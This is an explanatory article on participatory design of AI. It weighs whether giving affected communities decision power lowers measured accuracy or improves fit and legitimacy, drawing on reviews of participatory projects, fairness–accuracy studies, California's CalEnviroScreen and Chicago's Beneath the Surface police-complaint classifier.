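# Participatory design of AI systems: community legitimacy and technical performance

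## What participatory design of AI is, and the trade-off it is said to involve

Participatory design of AI means designing an AI system with the people who will use it or be affected by it. They may be benefit claimants whose applications a model scores, nurses who receive its alerts, or tenants whose landlord screens them with it. Their role can range from commenting on a screen layout to deciding that a city should not buy the system. Writers disagree about how much of that range counts as participatory design. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023), a brief from an American research institute, defines public participation as influence over a system's design and deployment that includes decision-making power. Much of what is called participatory design is consultation, in which a developer or agency asks for views but remains free to disregard them.

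Supporters and sceptics of participatory design both make claims that evidence could contradict. Supporters hold that giving the affected community decision power (the ability to settle a design question or stop a system) improves a system's fit and increases trust in it. The affected community is everyone whose life the outputs change, whether or not they use the system. Fit is how well the system suits the problem, the people and the working conditions where it operates. Sceptics hold that sharing power slows development and lowers measured accuracy. A fair test of either claim needs a baseline, such as a model built for the same job without participation, or the decisions staff made before a model was introduced.

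Official guidance relies heavily on the first claim. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and found five expected benefits of participation: rebalanced decision power, a better grasp of the social setting, earlier warning of risks, more understanding and trust, and public scrutiny. The evidence for these expectations is weaker than their popularity suggests. Katie Shilton, a co-leader of a research institute on trustworthy AI, calls participation a key requirement for people to trust AI in the University of Maryland's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026). Yet *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, a review by Magana Arango and Shilton, describes the link between participation and the trustworthiness of AI systems as "complex and unproven".

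Supporters largely concede that participation is slower and more expensive. Practitioners at commercial AI labs interviewed for *Going public* (2023) said that it is expensive and takes a lot of resources. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, accepts that meaningful participation is slower and more expensive than consultation, but argues that communities are more likely to trust and keep using the resulting system. The sceptics' claim about accuracy rests mostly on an argument about optimisation. A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score cannot improve that score by letting someone else pick a different version. This is correct, but it assumes that the developer searched well and that the score measures the right thing.

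### Origins

According to Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power*, participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions worked with researchers to shape factory conditions. One strand of this work taught workers about new technology so that their unions could negotiate over it. The unions' bargaining power gave the early participants their influence. Participatory action research, which Data & Society dates earlier, developed in several countries, and its best-known advocate in Latin America was the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda. Researchers in that tradition follow a community's lead in naming the problem, work on it with the community, and try to build the community's power over local decisions.

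American companies had other reasons for taking up the method. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, describe how large corporations that made office technology in the 1970s and 1980s brought in end users to improve their products and to save time and money. These firms adopted participation partly to go faster, which seems to conflict with the claim that it slows development. However, they wanted users' knowledge of daily office work and could get it without giving up control of the product. Their experience is therefore relevant to how much time and money it takes to consult users, but it provides little evidence about how much it takes to let users make decisions.

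The standard way to mark that difference comes from city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" the people who attend, and Arnstein counted neither as genuine participation. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Placation is the most easily mistaken for real influence, because citizens get to advise while "powerholders" keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) transfer some of that right to citizens. Without such a transfer, Arnstein wrote, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

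The ladder ranks processes only by how much power participants have, so a project's higher rung is not evidence that its system works better. That has to be judged from the project's results.

### Decisions that can change hands

In an AI project, developers could share or give away at least six decisions. For example, a city benefits office might want a model to select applications for investigation.

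- Whether to build the system. The office could simplify its forms or hire caseworkers instead.
- What to predict. The office may care about deliberate fraud but hold records only of past cases that ended in a repayment demand. If it trains the model on those, it is using a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters.
- Which data to use. Claimants might accept a check against income records and object to the use of their postcode.
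- Which errors matter most. Investigating an honest family and missing an overpayment do harm to different people.
- Where to set the threshold. The model gives each application a score, and the office investigates those above a cut-off that somebody has to choose.
- When to stop. Somebody also has to decide what result, in a trial or after launch, would end the project.

Examples exist for most of these. Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 projects, including one on sepsis in which clinicians checked how accurately a model identified known cases, the developers tuned it using their comments, and nurses helped design the interface. In another, communities of Wikipedia editors work with engineers to adapt automated moderation to their needs, and community audits check the result. Examples of community control after launch are harder to find. The OECD.AI post, which draws on fieldwork in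 Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, reports that governance tends to revert to whoever built or commissioned the system after the design phase.

### What "accuracy" measures

Technical performance is how well a system scores on a specified measure and dataset. Suppose the benefits office tests its model on 100 old applications, 10 of which contained a false claim.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
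|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest application | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right, or 86% (8 plus 78 out of 100). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are false claims, or 40% (8 out of 20). Recall is the share of false claims that the model flags, or 80% (8 out of 10). The 12 honest applicants it flags are the false positives, and the false positive rate is their share of all honest applicants, or about 13% (12 out of 90).

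If the threshold rises so far that the model flags nobody, it gets all 90 honest applications right and all 10 false claims wrong, so its accuracy rises to 90% while its recall falls to zero. This useless model scores higher than the working one on accuracy, the most familiar measure, because accuracy counts every error equally and honest applications greatly outnumber false claims. The charge that participation "lowers accuracy" therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the measure and the data. Meeting claimants' request for fewer false positives, for example, could easily raise one of these figures and lower another.

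The table leaves out some facts that matter for fit, such as whether the office has enough staff to investigate 20 cases properly, whether an honest applicant loses a month's rent while waiting, and whether the 10 "false claims" were fraud or mistakes on a confusing form.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

The other benefit supporters promise is trust, which is often mentioned alongside "legitimacy", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Perceived legitimacy, which a survey can measure, is people's belief that a system and those who run it have the right to decide. Justified legitimacy is whether that right holds up under argument, whatever people believe, so a survey can't settle it. Birhane and colleagues give a historical example of the gap between the two. In the 1920s, British colonial administrations in tropical Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from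 this appearance of participation, while obliging local people to live under colonial rules. The reverse also happens when an agency has a sound legal mandate and a fair procedure but the public rejects both.

Magana Arango and Shilton similarly distinguish people's trust in a system from the system's trustworthiness. Trust is close to perceived legitimacy but distinct from it. A claimant may accept that the benefits office has the right to decide and still doubt that its model works well.

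Political scientists also distinguish three sources of legitimacy: who decides (input legitimacy), how they decide (throughput legitimacy) and how good the results are (output legitimacy). For the benefits office, input legitimacy might come from a panel of claimants with a vote on the threshold, throughput legitimacy from published reasons and a right of appeal, and output legitimacy from catching false claims while leaving honest families alone. Participation directly affects who decides. It can also improve the procedure if the meetings are open and the participants learn what happened to their advice, but whether it improves the results is the empirical question.

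In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) separate an instrumental reason for participation, that it leads to better outcomes, from a normative one, that including the people affected is right in itself. Someone who holds the normative view can accept some loss of accuracy, so a study that finds such a loss will not refute them. But if the claimants' panel picks a worse model, the extra honest applicants put under investigation have their own grounds for complaint, and most of them were never on the panel. An elected council can also object that it already has a mandate, which a workshop of volunteers lacks. Even Birhane and colleagues, who favour more participation, list among its limits the danger that people treat it as a substitute for democratic government and regulation.

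### How much power participants have had

Delgado and colleagues have made the most detailed count so far of what participants get to decide. They collected 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. They placed each project on a scale of four modes. Developers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing existing options, collaborate with them on new designs, or let them own the process, so that participants shape the procedure as well as decide the outcome.

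Most of the projects mainly consulted participants. All 80 let them shape the user interface, such as how a system explains its outputs. Only 8 involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose, and 8 took input on the model's type, features, training objective or decision thresholds. Even that last count overstates how many projects let participants decide these things, since giving input is less than deciding. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 cases, and 57 of the 68 projects that asked for preferences or values did so only once. Three projects kept community members involved from start to finish.

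No project allowed participants to rule out AI. As Delgado and colleagues recognise, this partly results from their method, because a community that refused the technology would not have produced a paper about an AI system. Their search also used terms such as "human-centered", which may have included projects that never promised to share power. But the interviews suggest that many researchers had wanted to do more than consult people. They said deadlines, short grants, tenure requirements and management targets left time for little else.

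Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) used Arnstein's ladder in *Power and Public Participation in AI* and similarly found that most of the recent scholarship they examined informs or consults participants. They also found that papers often make it hard to tell how much power participants had, so every count of this kind contains some error.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), the largest of the newer, broader reviews, catalogued 131 projects. It includes a project only if public documents show a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions, which excludes most mere consultation. It classed 39 projects as community-led and only 6 as public consultation, but because of that rule, these counts don't show that consultation is rare in general. Even among the projects it included, participants were seldom involved in building or training the model. Participation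 appears in problem formulation in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in 9.

Smaller studies have found the same. In the cases in *Participatory AI* (2025), researchers mostly kept control of model architecture, training and objectives. In a partial exception from education, students' annotations directly shaped how a model specialised. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviews 26 papers chosen for their concern with social justice, where one might expect researchers to share the most power. Eighteen of the papers concentrate on defining the problem. The most common relationship between researchers and participants, described in 10 papers, is an exchange of information, while 5 papers practise or advocate a partnership with shared power.

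Stronger forms of participation exist. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, applied the four-mode scale to 37 projects and placed 10 at least partly in the "own" category, including a worker-led campaign that gathered data on how algorithms set pay. They chose the projects for variety, so 10 out of 37 is not an estimate of how common ownership is. The finding that participants rarely shape the model has held up since 2023. It is unknown whether plain consultation has become less common, because none of the newer reviews used a sample that could show this.

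Nearly all of this describes projects that someone chose to write up as participatory. Ordinary commercial development probably shares less power. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners and found that customer value and legal compliance were the main reasons for involving outsiders. *Going public* found piecemeal efforts inside commercial labs, but these gave participants no decision-making power. Direct tests of how participants' decision-making power affects a system must therefore come from a fairly small set of unusual cases.

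## How a community's choice can lower or raise a model's measured accuracy

The sceptics' argument about accuracy is a short piece of mathematics. Suppose a developer has a set *M* of candidate models and a score *S*, such as accuracy on a fixed set of old cases, and picks the model with the highest score. A community then rules out some of the candidates, for example every model that uses a claimant's postcode, much as Amsterdam removed certain variables from its welfare model. That leaves a smaller set *R*. Every model in *R* was already in *M*, so:

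best *S* in *R* ≤ best *S* in *M*

If the top model survives, or another model ties with it, the best score stays where it was. Otherwise it falls. It cannot rise.

This argument is valid, but it doesn't establish whether the loss is twenty points or a hundredth of a point. It also assumes that developers search all of *M*. If they don't, a community could raise their score by pointing them to a candidate they missed. If the community supplies new data or a new idea for a model, it enlarges *M* and the inequality no longer applies.

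The inequality also isn't guaranteed to hold for new cases. If a developer compares a thousand models on a few hundred old applications, the winner's lead will be partly luck, and the model that came second may do better on next year's applications. So a restriction that lowers the score in testing may not lower it in use, even on the developer's own measure.

### Near-equal models

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose the benefits office has two models that are each wrong about 14 applications in 100. If they make their mistakes on different applications, they disagree about 28 in 100. The models are equally accurate, but an honest applicant whom only one of them flags has a strong reason to prefer the other. If claimants rule one out, the office can use the other with no loss of measured accuracy.

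Models used in real public programmes can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much accuracy models lost in four settings when they were adjusted to treat groups more equally. Three settings came from their own projects with governments, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers request donations for classroom supplies. Each programme could help only a fixed number of people, buildings or requests, so they judged each model by its precision among the cases it ranked highest.

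| Setting | What the model predicts | Places on the list | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race |
| San Jose, California | Housing violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| El Salvador | Student not returning to school next year | 10,000 | 25% | Age for school grade |
| DonorsChoose | Request not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

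The base rate is how common the outcome is, which is also the precision a random list would achieve. The models' precision was roughly twice the base rate in three settings and more than four times the base rate in Johnson County, where the aim was to offer mental health care to people at risk of returning to jail.

When Rodolfa and colleagues chose models for precision alone, recall was much higher for some groups than for others. In Johnson County, it was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and in El Salvador the disparity between students of normal age and older students reached 250%. The team then set a separate cut-off for each group to equalize recall without changing the length of the list, and tested these cut-offs on later cases. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

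The likely reason is that people just above and just below the cut-off of a short list are much alike. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that equal recall in Johnson County meant giving 40 of the 500 places to different people. If 50% of those who lost a place would have gone back to jail, compared with 45% of those who gained one, the list would include two fewer people in need, a loss of 0.4 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and expect a larger loss where a programme can reach many more people or where the data predict the outcome much less well for one group.

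None of the differences in precision was statistically significant, but with only five to ten test periods per setting, the tests could easily have missed a small loss. The limit of one percentage point is more informative, though even a loss of that size would amount to 100 students on El Salvador's list. All four programmes offered help, whereas the benefits office selects people for investigation, where false positives do more harm. The method also requires knowing each person's group, so a community that banned any use of race would rule it out. Rodolfa and colleagues set the restriction themselves, guided by the priorities of policymakers and other stakeholders. Their study is good evidence of how one kind of restriction affects precision, but it contains little about what a community would choose.

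A later experiment did ask the public. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, took a standard exercise in machine learning, which is to predict from US census survey data whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. They listed four decisions that a developer would have to make:

- which racial and ethnic groups' records to train on
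- whether to use race and sex as inputs
- how to group people's incomes, if at all
- whether to use a simple model or a complex one

The team trained all 16,352 models that the options can produce. They also asked 517 visitors to a music-themed citizen science website to make the same decisions, along with four about how to evaluate the result. The visitors had just played a game of guessing which songs AI had made.

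Many of the models had almost the same performance but very different gaps between racial groups, which fits what Rodolfa and colleagues had found. (The performance measure was the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.) But Simson and colleagues also found a frontier, a set of models for which neither fairness nor performance could improve without the other getting worse. A community that starts from a model well short of the frontier can gain fairness without losing performance until it reaches the frontier. The trade-off can therefore be negligible for one restriction and real for another, even on a single dataset.

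The participants' most popular combination of choices produced a model very close to the frontier. This is encouraging about the public's judgement, but it is a weak test of the sceptics' claim because the combination restricted almost nothing. It kept every group's records, used every input, left incomes unchanged and used the complex model, so a developer who cared only about the score might well have chosen it too.

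Less reassuringly, the second most popular choice of training data was the records of White people only, though Simson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the question may have contributed to this. Participants were also somewhat more likely to include a group if they belonged to it. They were people who happened to visit the website, in the United States and elsewhere, and the system was hypothetical, so their choices had no consequences for them. Simson and colleagues warn that majority votes can reinforce existing imbalances of power. They suggest that participants could instead rule out options they find unacceptable and leave developers to choose among the rest, which is the move from *M* to *R*.

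Participants split almost evenly on whether a fair model has equal recall or equal precision across groups. Search cannot settle this because they disagree about what to score.

### Scores that rest on a proxy label

The inequality takes the score as given, but a community may have good reason to question it. The benefits office scores its models against its record of repayment demands, a proxy for false claims. Suppose the record is wrong in 15 of 100 old cases, perhaps because investigators spent most of their time in a few districts and missed false claims elsewhere. Model A uses postcodes and has learned where investigators used to look. Claimants object to the use of postcodes, so the office also builds model B without them.

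| | Agrees with the record where the record is right (85 cases) | Agrees with the record where the record is wrong (15 cases) | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 12 | 90% | 81% |
| Model B | 80 | 6 | 86% | 89% |

Measured accuracy is the sum of the first two columns, because the office marks a model right whenever it matches the record. But where the record is wrong, a model is right only when it disagrees with the record, so model A actually gets 81 cases right (78 plus 3) and model B gets 89 (80 plus 9). The claimants' restriction therefore raises actual accuracy by eight points, even though it lowers measured accuracy by four.

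The office can't see the last column. Anyone who dislikes a model can say that its label is wrong, and a community can be mistaken about this as easily as a developer, so the objection needs evidence. One way to get it would be to thoroughly investigate a random sample of old applications, including ones nobody had suspected. If the claimants are right, investigators will find false claims in places where the record has none.

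Sometimes people disagree about the aim, and better records would not settle the dispute. In Johnson County, predicting jail bookings makes sense if the aim is to keep people out of jail. But bookings are a poor record of who needs mental health care, because they omit people in crisis whom the police never arrest and increase where policing is heavier. Residents who wanted the programme to reach the sickest people first could reject jail bookings as the label, and they would have little reason to mind a drop in precision on that measure.

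### CalEnviroScreen, a ranking with no right answer to check

Some public systems have no outcome to test against, not even a proxy. One is CalEnviroScreen, which ranks California's census tracts (areas roughly the size of a neighbourhood) by pollution and by how vulnerable residents are to it. It combines indicators using a formula rather than machine learning, but its designers face many of the same choices about data, measures and cut-offs. The state's environmental agency, CalEPA, designates the top quarter of tracts as "disadvantaged communities", and state law reserves for them at least 25% of the money polluting companies pay under California's climate programme.

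In *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023) rebuilt version 4.0 of the tool, which used 21 variables for 8,035 tracts. They varied the health measures, how each variable was scaled and how the variables were added up, using only options an expert could defend. Across these versions, 16.1% of all tracts could gain or lose designation, a large share given that only 25% are designated. Changing only the scaling method, from percentile ranks to a more common one, changed 5.3% of the designated tracts. A tract at the cut-off could move by 44 percentile ranks between plausible versions, while a tract at the 95th percentile could move by 18.

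Huynh and colleagues estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104% (95% confidence interval, 62% to 145%), a total of $2.08 billion over four years across 2,007 tracts. They based the estimate on the previous version, 3.0, because the newer one had not yet been used to allocate enough funding.

Nobody can measure "disadvantage" directly, so a community that insists on one reasonable version of the formula over another gives up no accuracy. But its choice does take money from other communities, because the tool designates only the top quarter of tracts for funding. Huynh and colleagues point out that the tool measures respiratory health by emergency room visits for asthma, which undercounts people who seldom use emergency rooms. Using survey data on chronic lung disease would designate more tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad. They also found that another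 sensible-seeming change, adding cancer and kidney disease to the health measures, would take designation away from tracts with large Black populations, because it would give less weight to low birthweight, which particularly affects Black infants. A panel that included only one of these groups could make a defensible choice that harmed the other. Officials have the same freedom to choose a formula, and when Huynh and colleagues deliberately searched for settings that favoured one political party, they could increase its advantage by up to 39%.

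The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state office that maintains CalEnviroScreen, had taken comments and held workshops for years, but OEHHA (2026) describes community engagement beyond that as limited. For the next version, 5.0, the office worked with eight community organisations in 2024 and 2025 to design the changes together. The changes include counting diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution such as gas stations.

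The office released the final version in July 2026, and dozens of groups in the San Francisco Bay Area objected, CalMatters (2026) reported. Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin had ranked in the top quarter in the draft but not in the final version. Malcolm Yeung, who runs a community development organisation in Chinatown, said the tool disadvantaged dense urban areas in the region. The office replied that it had added newer data and corrected errors, and that the effect on indicator scores in the area was very minor. Both accounts can be true, because Huynh and colleagues found that small changes to the formula can move a tract near the cut-off across it. There is no true ranking to compare against, so no accuracy test can settle whether the draft or the final version treated Chinatown correctly.

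CalEPA instead made its cut-off less strict. Its *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026) covers the top quarter of tracts on the overall score and adds the top 5% on pollution alone, tribal lands, and any tract that overlaps by at least a quarter with one on the 2022 list. Huynh and colleagues had recommended combining versions in this way. In their analysis, using two versions of the tool together made designations 40.7% less sensitive to modelling choices. The drawback is that more places share the reserved money.

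Two of the auditors went further in a public comment, written with a colleague for The Upstream Evidence Project (2026), a group of scientists and policy experts. They argued that nobody can validate a single combined score and that CalEPA should not rely on it alone. They proposed designating tracts by separate indicators, so that money for clean water would go where the water is contaminated. The office defends the combined score as transparent, fair and applicable across the state. An advantage of the auditors' proposal is that contamination can be measured, so a community's objection to a water ranking could be shown to be right or wrong.

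### Uptake

A score on old cases also leaves out how staff use the tool. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers are right in 70% of cases when they decide alone. Tool A is right in 80%, but caseworkers follow it in only half of cases. Tool B, which claimants have restricted, is right in 78%, and caseworkers follow it in 90% of cases. When caseworkers don't follow a tool, they decide as they would have without it.

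| | Tool's accuracy | Uptake | Right when staff follow it | Right when staff decide alone | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 80% | 50% | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75 |
| Tool B | 78% | 90% | 70.2 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 77.2 |

Tool B leads to more correct decisions even though it is less accurate. The total is the number of decisions caseworkers get right on their own, plus uptake times the tool's advantage over them. This gives 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 75 for A and 70 + 0.9 × 8 = 77.2 for B. B needs an uptake above 62.5% to beat A's 75, because 8 × 0.625 = 5. If caseworkers followed both tools equally often, A would lead to more correct decisions at any uptake above zero.

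The example therefore helps the supporters' case only if the restriction itself raises uptake. Experiments would need to test this, and there is reason to doubt it, because the claimants chose the restriction but the caseworkers decide whether to follow the tool. Caseworkers who had no part in the choice may be no more willing to follow B than A. They may even resent B if the claimants have removed information the caseworkers find useful.

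The calculation also assumes that staff follow a tool just as often when it is wrong as when it is right, which is probably false. If they could tell when it was wrong and set those cases aside first, they would follow A in 50 cases, all of them right, and get 35 of the other 50 right by themselves, for a total of 85. With B, the 90 cases they followed would include all 78 that it had right, and they would get 7 of the other 10 right by themselves, also for a total of 85. B's advantage disappears because low uptake of A now reflects good judgement about when to use it.

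Staff might also follow a tool only when it agrees with them. B might match the caseworkers' own decisions in 90 of 100 cases and be right in 9 of the 10 where it differs. If they ignored it in those 10, the office would record 90% uptake but still get only 70 cases right, the same number as before it had the tool.

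## Community knowledge in training data and testing

A community can also raise the best available score by giving developers better categories, labels or data. Claimants might explain to the benefits office that "failure to report a change" covers both hidden income and a letter lost in the post, so its records need two categories instead of one. They could also label old case files, supply facts the office never collected, or notice errors that the office's test can't detect. If they correct the training labels, the office has to correct its test cases too, or the improved model may look worse, as the model without postcodes did.

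### Five parts of an evaluation

In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) make the scientific case for involving the public in testing AI systems and name five parts of an evaluation that public involvement can improve. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyses data on human rights violations.

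The first is equipoise, which in medical trials usually means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability*, a summary of the article, uses the word for a situation in which people who disagree or are unsure commit to a shared process and accept the outcome. The benefits office and a claimants' group might agree before a trial that a false positive rate above 10% would end the project. Their agreement would stop either side from changing the standard after seeing the result, though it would not make the measured rate more accurate.

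Measurement involves choosing what to record. HRDAG gives the example of a hospital that uses spending as a proxy label for patients' health, like those discussed above. Spending can fall because patients stop going to the doctor or because doctors stop ordering screening tests. Patients and nurses may know about these changes before they appear in any health record.

Matias ran a field experiment on Reddit, a discussion site where users' activity affects which posts the recommendation algorithm promotes. The experiment tested whether encouraging people to fact-check articles changed how the algorithm treated unreliable news. An engineer trying to explain the algorithm's behavior from its code alone could miss such an effect, because it depends partly on what users do.

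A standard test can hide a model's poor performance on honest applicants from heavily investigated districts. The test, called the AUC, pairs every false claim with every honest application and measures how often the model gives the false claim the higher score. Suppose an office's model for detecting false claims has an AUC of 80%. When the honest applicant lives in a heavily investigated district and the false claim comes from elsewhere, the model might rank only 60% of pairs correctly. When the locations are reversed, it might rank 96% correctly. If each of these two kinds makes up a quarter of all pairs and the model ranks 82% of the rest correctly, the overall AUC is still 80%.

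*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* describes how the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and the American Civil Liberties Union reanalysed the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare risk score used in Pennsylvania. They found a ranking bias against Black families that the original AUC test had not shown. A statistician could have run the same check without consulting anyone, but there are far more ways to split the data than any evaluator will try, and affected families can give evaluators a reason to try that one.

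The last part, interpretation, is deciding what a result means. If applications fall after the office introduces its model, officials may conclude that the model deters fraud. Claimants may know of honest people who have given up applying, and the office could then survey former applicants to find out how common that is.

Matias and Price support these ideas with a review of earlier research and with case studies, several from their own work. This is good evidence that public involvement can uncover errors, but it doesn't establish how often that happens or how many of the errors a careful team of outsiders would have found. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, Price's account of the research for a general audience, goes further, concluding that "public participation improves the science of AI." The project it covers at greatest length is a good test of that conclusion.

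### Beneath the Surface

Invisible Institute, a journalism nonprofit in Chicago, has spent years publishing records of complaints against the city's police. For a long time, the data it obtained gave a category for each complaint but omitted the complainant's account. Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface* explains that this was a problem because the person who takes a complaint gives it one primary category, even if it contains several allegations. HRDAG's *How Machine Learning Makes Visible Gender-Based Violence by Police* (2021) describes how the department may code a complaint of sexual misconduct during a search as "improper search of person". Anyone looking for sexual misconduct in the official data will then miss that complaint.

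A lawsuit, *Green v. Chicago Police Department*, gave the institute the text of about 27,000 complaints from 2011 to 2015, too many for a small newsroom to read closely. Trina Reynolds-Tyler, the institute's data director, decided to have volunteers read and label some of them and to train a model on those labels.

Reynolds-Tyler began with focus groups of people affected by gender-based violence. According to America Amplified's interview *A Pulitzer for community-engaged investigative work!*, the first volunteers were all women, with one group under 35 and another over 50. Each week they read, labelled and discussed complaints. HRDAG trained the readers, who included community organisers and human rights experts. Their categories included sexual violation, home invasion, neglect, use of force, stalking or domestic violence, and the policing of parents and children. Unlike the police department's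 primary category, these labels could record an allegation that was not the main subject of a complaint.

Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches* reports that more than 200 volunteers labelled over 4,000 complaints in five months, or about 15% of the total. Reynolds-Tyler and HRDAG's Tarak Shah used the labels to train a classifier, named Judy, and ran it on the rest. Reynolds-Tyler told Khwaja (2021), in *Vol. 3 Issue 11* of the institute's newsletter, that the classifier groups complaints that probably concern a given topic, so that researchers know which ones to read. It is a search tool and makes no decisions about officers or complainants.

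The team then compared the new labels with the department's own. Price writes that the department often played down the severity of complaints, for instance by describing an "inappropriate search" where volunteers had classed the complaint as sexual assault or rape. Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* (2024) reports that the search also found 54 allegations about the handling of missing-person cases.

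Price gives no figure for how often the two sets of labels disagreed about severity. They may have disagreed because police staff chose milder descriptions, or because the rule of one category per complaint hid some allegations however carefully staff applied it. Complaints with a single allegation could help separate these explanations, because the rule would not hide anything in them. Either way, the official data would mislead anyone who used it to count sexual misconduct.

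Other people can check the volunteers' labels, which is an advantage over many training labels. Each label records whether the text contains an allegation, so a second reader can check it against the text. Neither the volunteers nor the classifier can determine whether the officer did what the complaint describes.

The accounts by Invisible Institute, HRDAG and Nieman Lab don't give the classifier's precision or recall. Low precision in a search tool mostly wastes readers' time, but with low recall they miss allegations. Recall is also harder to measure, because someone has to look for allegations among the complaints the model didn't select. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier selects 500 of the 23,000 unlabelled complaints as likely to concern missing persons, and readers confirm 50. Its precision is only 10%, but readers have 22,500 fewer complaints to read.

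To estimate recall, the team reads a random 500 of the other 22,500 complaints and finds no missing-person allegations. Finding none in a sample of 500 is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6% (a rule of thumb for 95% confidence is three divided by the sample size). At that rate, about 135 allegations would remain among the 22,500, and the classifier would have found only 50 out of 185, a recall of 27%. To rule this out, the team would need a much larger sample, or one weighted towards complaints that narrowly missed selection. For the same reason, the real figure of 54 is best read as a minimum. It shows that such complaints existed and recurred, but it is not enough to estimate how common they were.

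Beneath the Surface shows that participation can work, but it does not measure the effect of participation, because no comparable classifier built without it exists. Compared with the police categories, the new labels clearly recovered lost information, but paid annotators with the same instructions might have recovered it too. A direct test would give the same 500 complaints to community volunteers, paid annotators and a current language model, train or prompt a classifier with each set of labels, and compare the results with a careful reading by a mixed panel. It would also have to record who thought of the categories, since annotators who receive a finished list benefit from the community's work.

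### Missing persons and a misleading label

The volunteers also changed what the project investigated. They noticed how often people complained that police had failed to respond to missing-person reports. Reynolds-Tyler and Sarah Conway, a reporter at the Chicago newsroom City Bureau, followed up on these complaints in an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. HRDAG helped them analyse the police department's digital records of missing-person cases from 2000 to 2022.

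The reporters wanted to know how often police found the missing person, but the database had no field for that. When they asked, the department pointed them to the status of each investigation and said "closed non-criminal" meant the person had probably been found. Reynolds-Tyler, Passmore and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99% of reports had this status. They believe the department based the figures it gave the City Council about how often people are located on this status, and they consider those figures misleading.

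An officer closed the missing-person case of Jahmeshia Conner, who was 12, as non-criminal after recording that her mother had identified her body and that a homicide investigation was under way. The department often opens a separate record for a homicide, so someone who looks only at the missing-person data sees the same status for a murdered child as for an adult who came home from an unannounced holiday. HRDAG's *How Review of Police Data Verified Neglect of Missing Black Women* (2023) describes a review of several dozen widely publicised cases. The team found 11 that police had closed as non-criminal although a homicide case existed, and 4 that police had closed before anyone found the person. Two of those four cases involved Black teenage girls who were later found murdered.

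These counts can't provide an error rate for the whole database, because cases that attract news coverage are more likely to have ended badly. They do show that the status is an unreliable record of safe returns. A model that predicted "closed non-criminal" for every report would match this field more than 99% of the time. If its developers took the field to mean "found safe", testing the model on more cases from the same database would only make them more confident in that mistake.

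Volunteers pointed to the problem, and reporters and data scientists then established it with public records requests and individual case files. The complaints the volunteers had read provided the reason to open the missing-person data. An experienced analyst might have become suspicious of a field with almost no variation, but would first have needed a reason to look at the data.

### Can evaluators rely on what participants contribute?

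Matias and Price draw on the literature on participatory science and their case studies to respond to common worries about the generality, subjectivity, reliability and practical demands of participatory research. The Chicago work is useful for checking how widely their answers apply.

Knowledge from one community may not hold elsewhere. Categories that suit Chicago complaints from 2011 to 2015 may be a poor fit for another city, or even for Chicago today. This is not a problem for a team that wants to understand those particular complaints, but it is if another city adopts the classifier without labelling a sample of its own complaints and testing on them. General-purpose labels may work in many cities but miss what matters locally.

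Subjectivity in labelling is a harder problem. People who volunteer for a project on police violence may be more likely than others to read an ambiguous complaint as a violation. Police staff who categorise complaints about colleagues also have a conflict of interest. Since neither group is neutral, a useful check is to have different groups label the same complaints independently.

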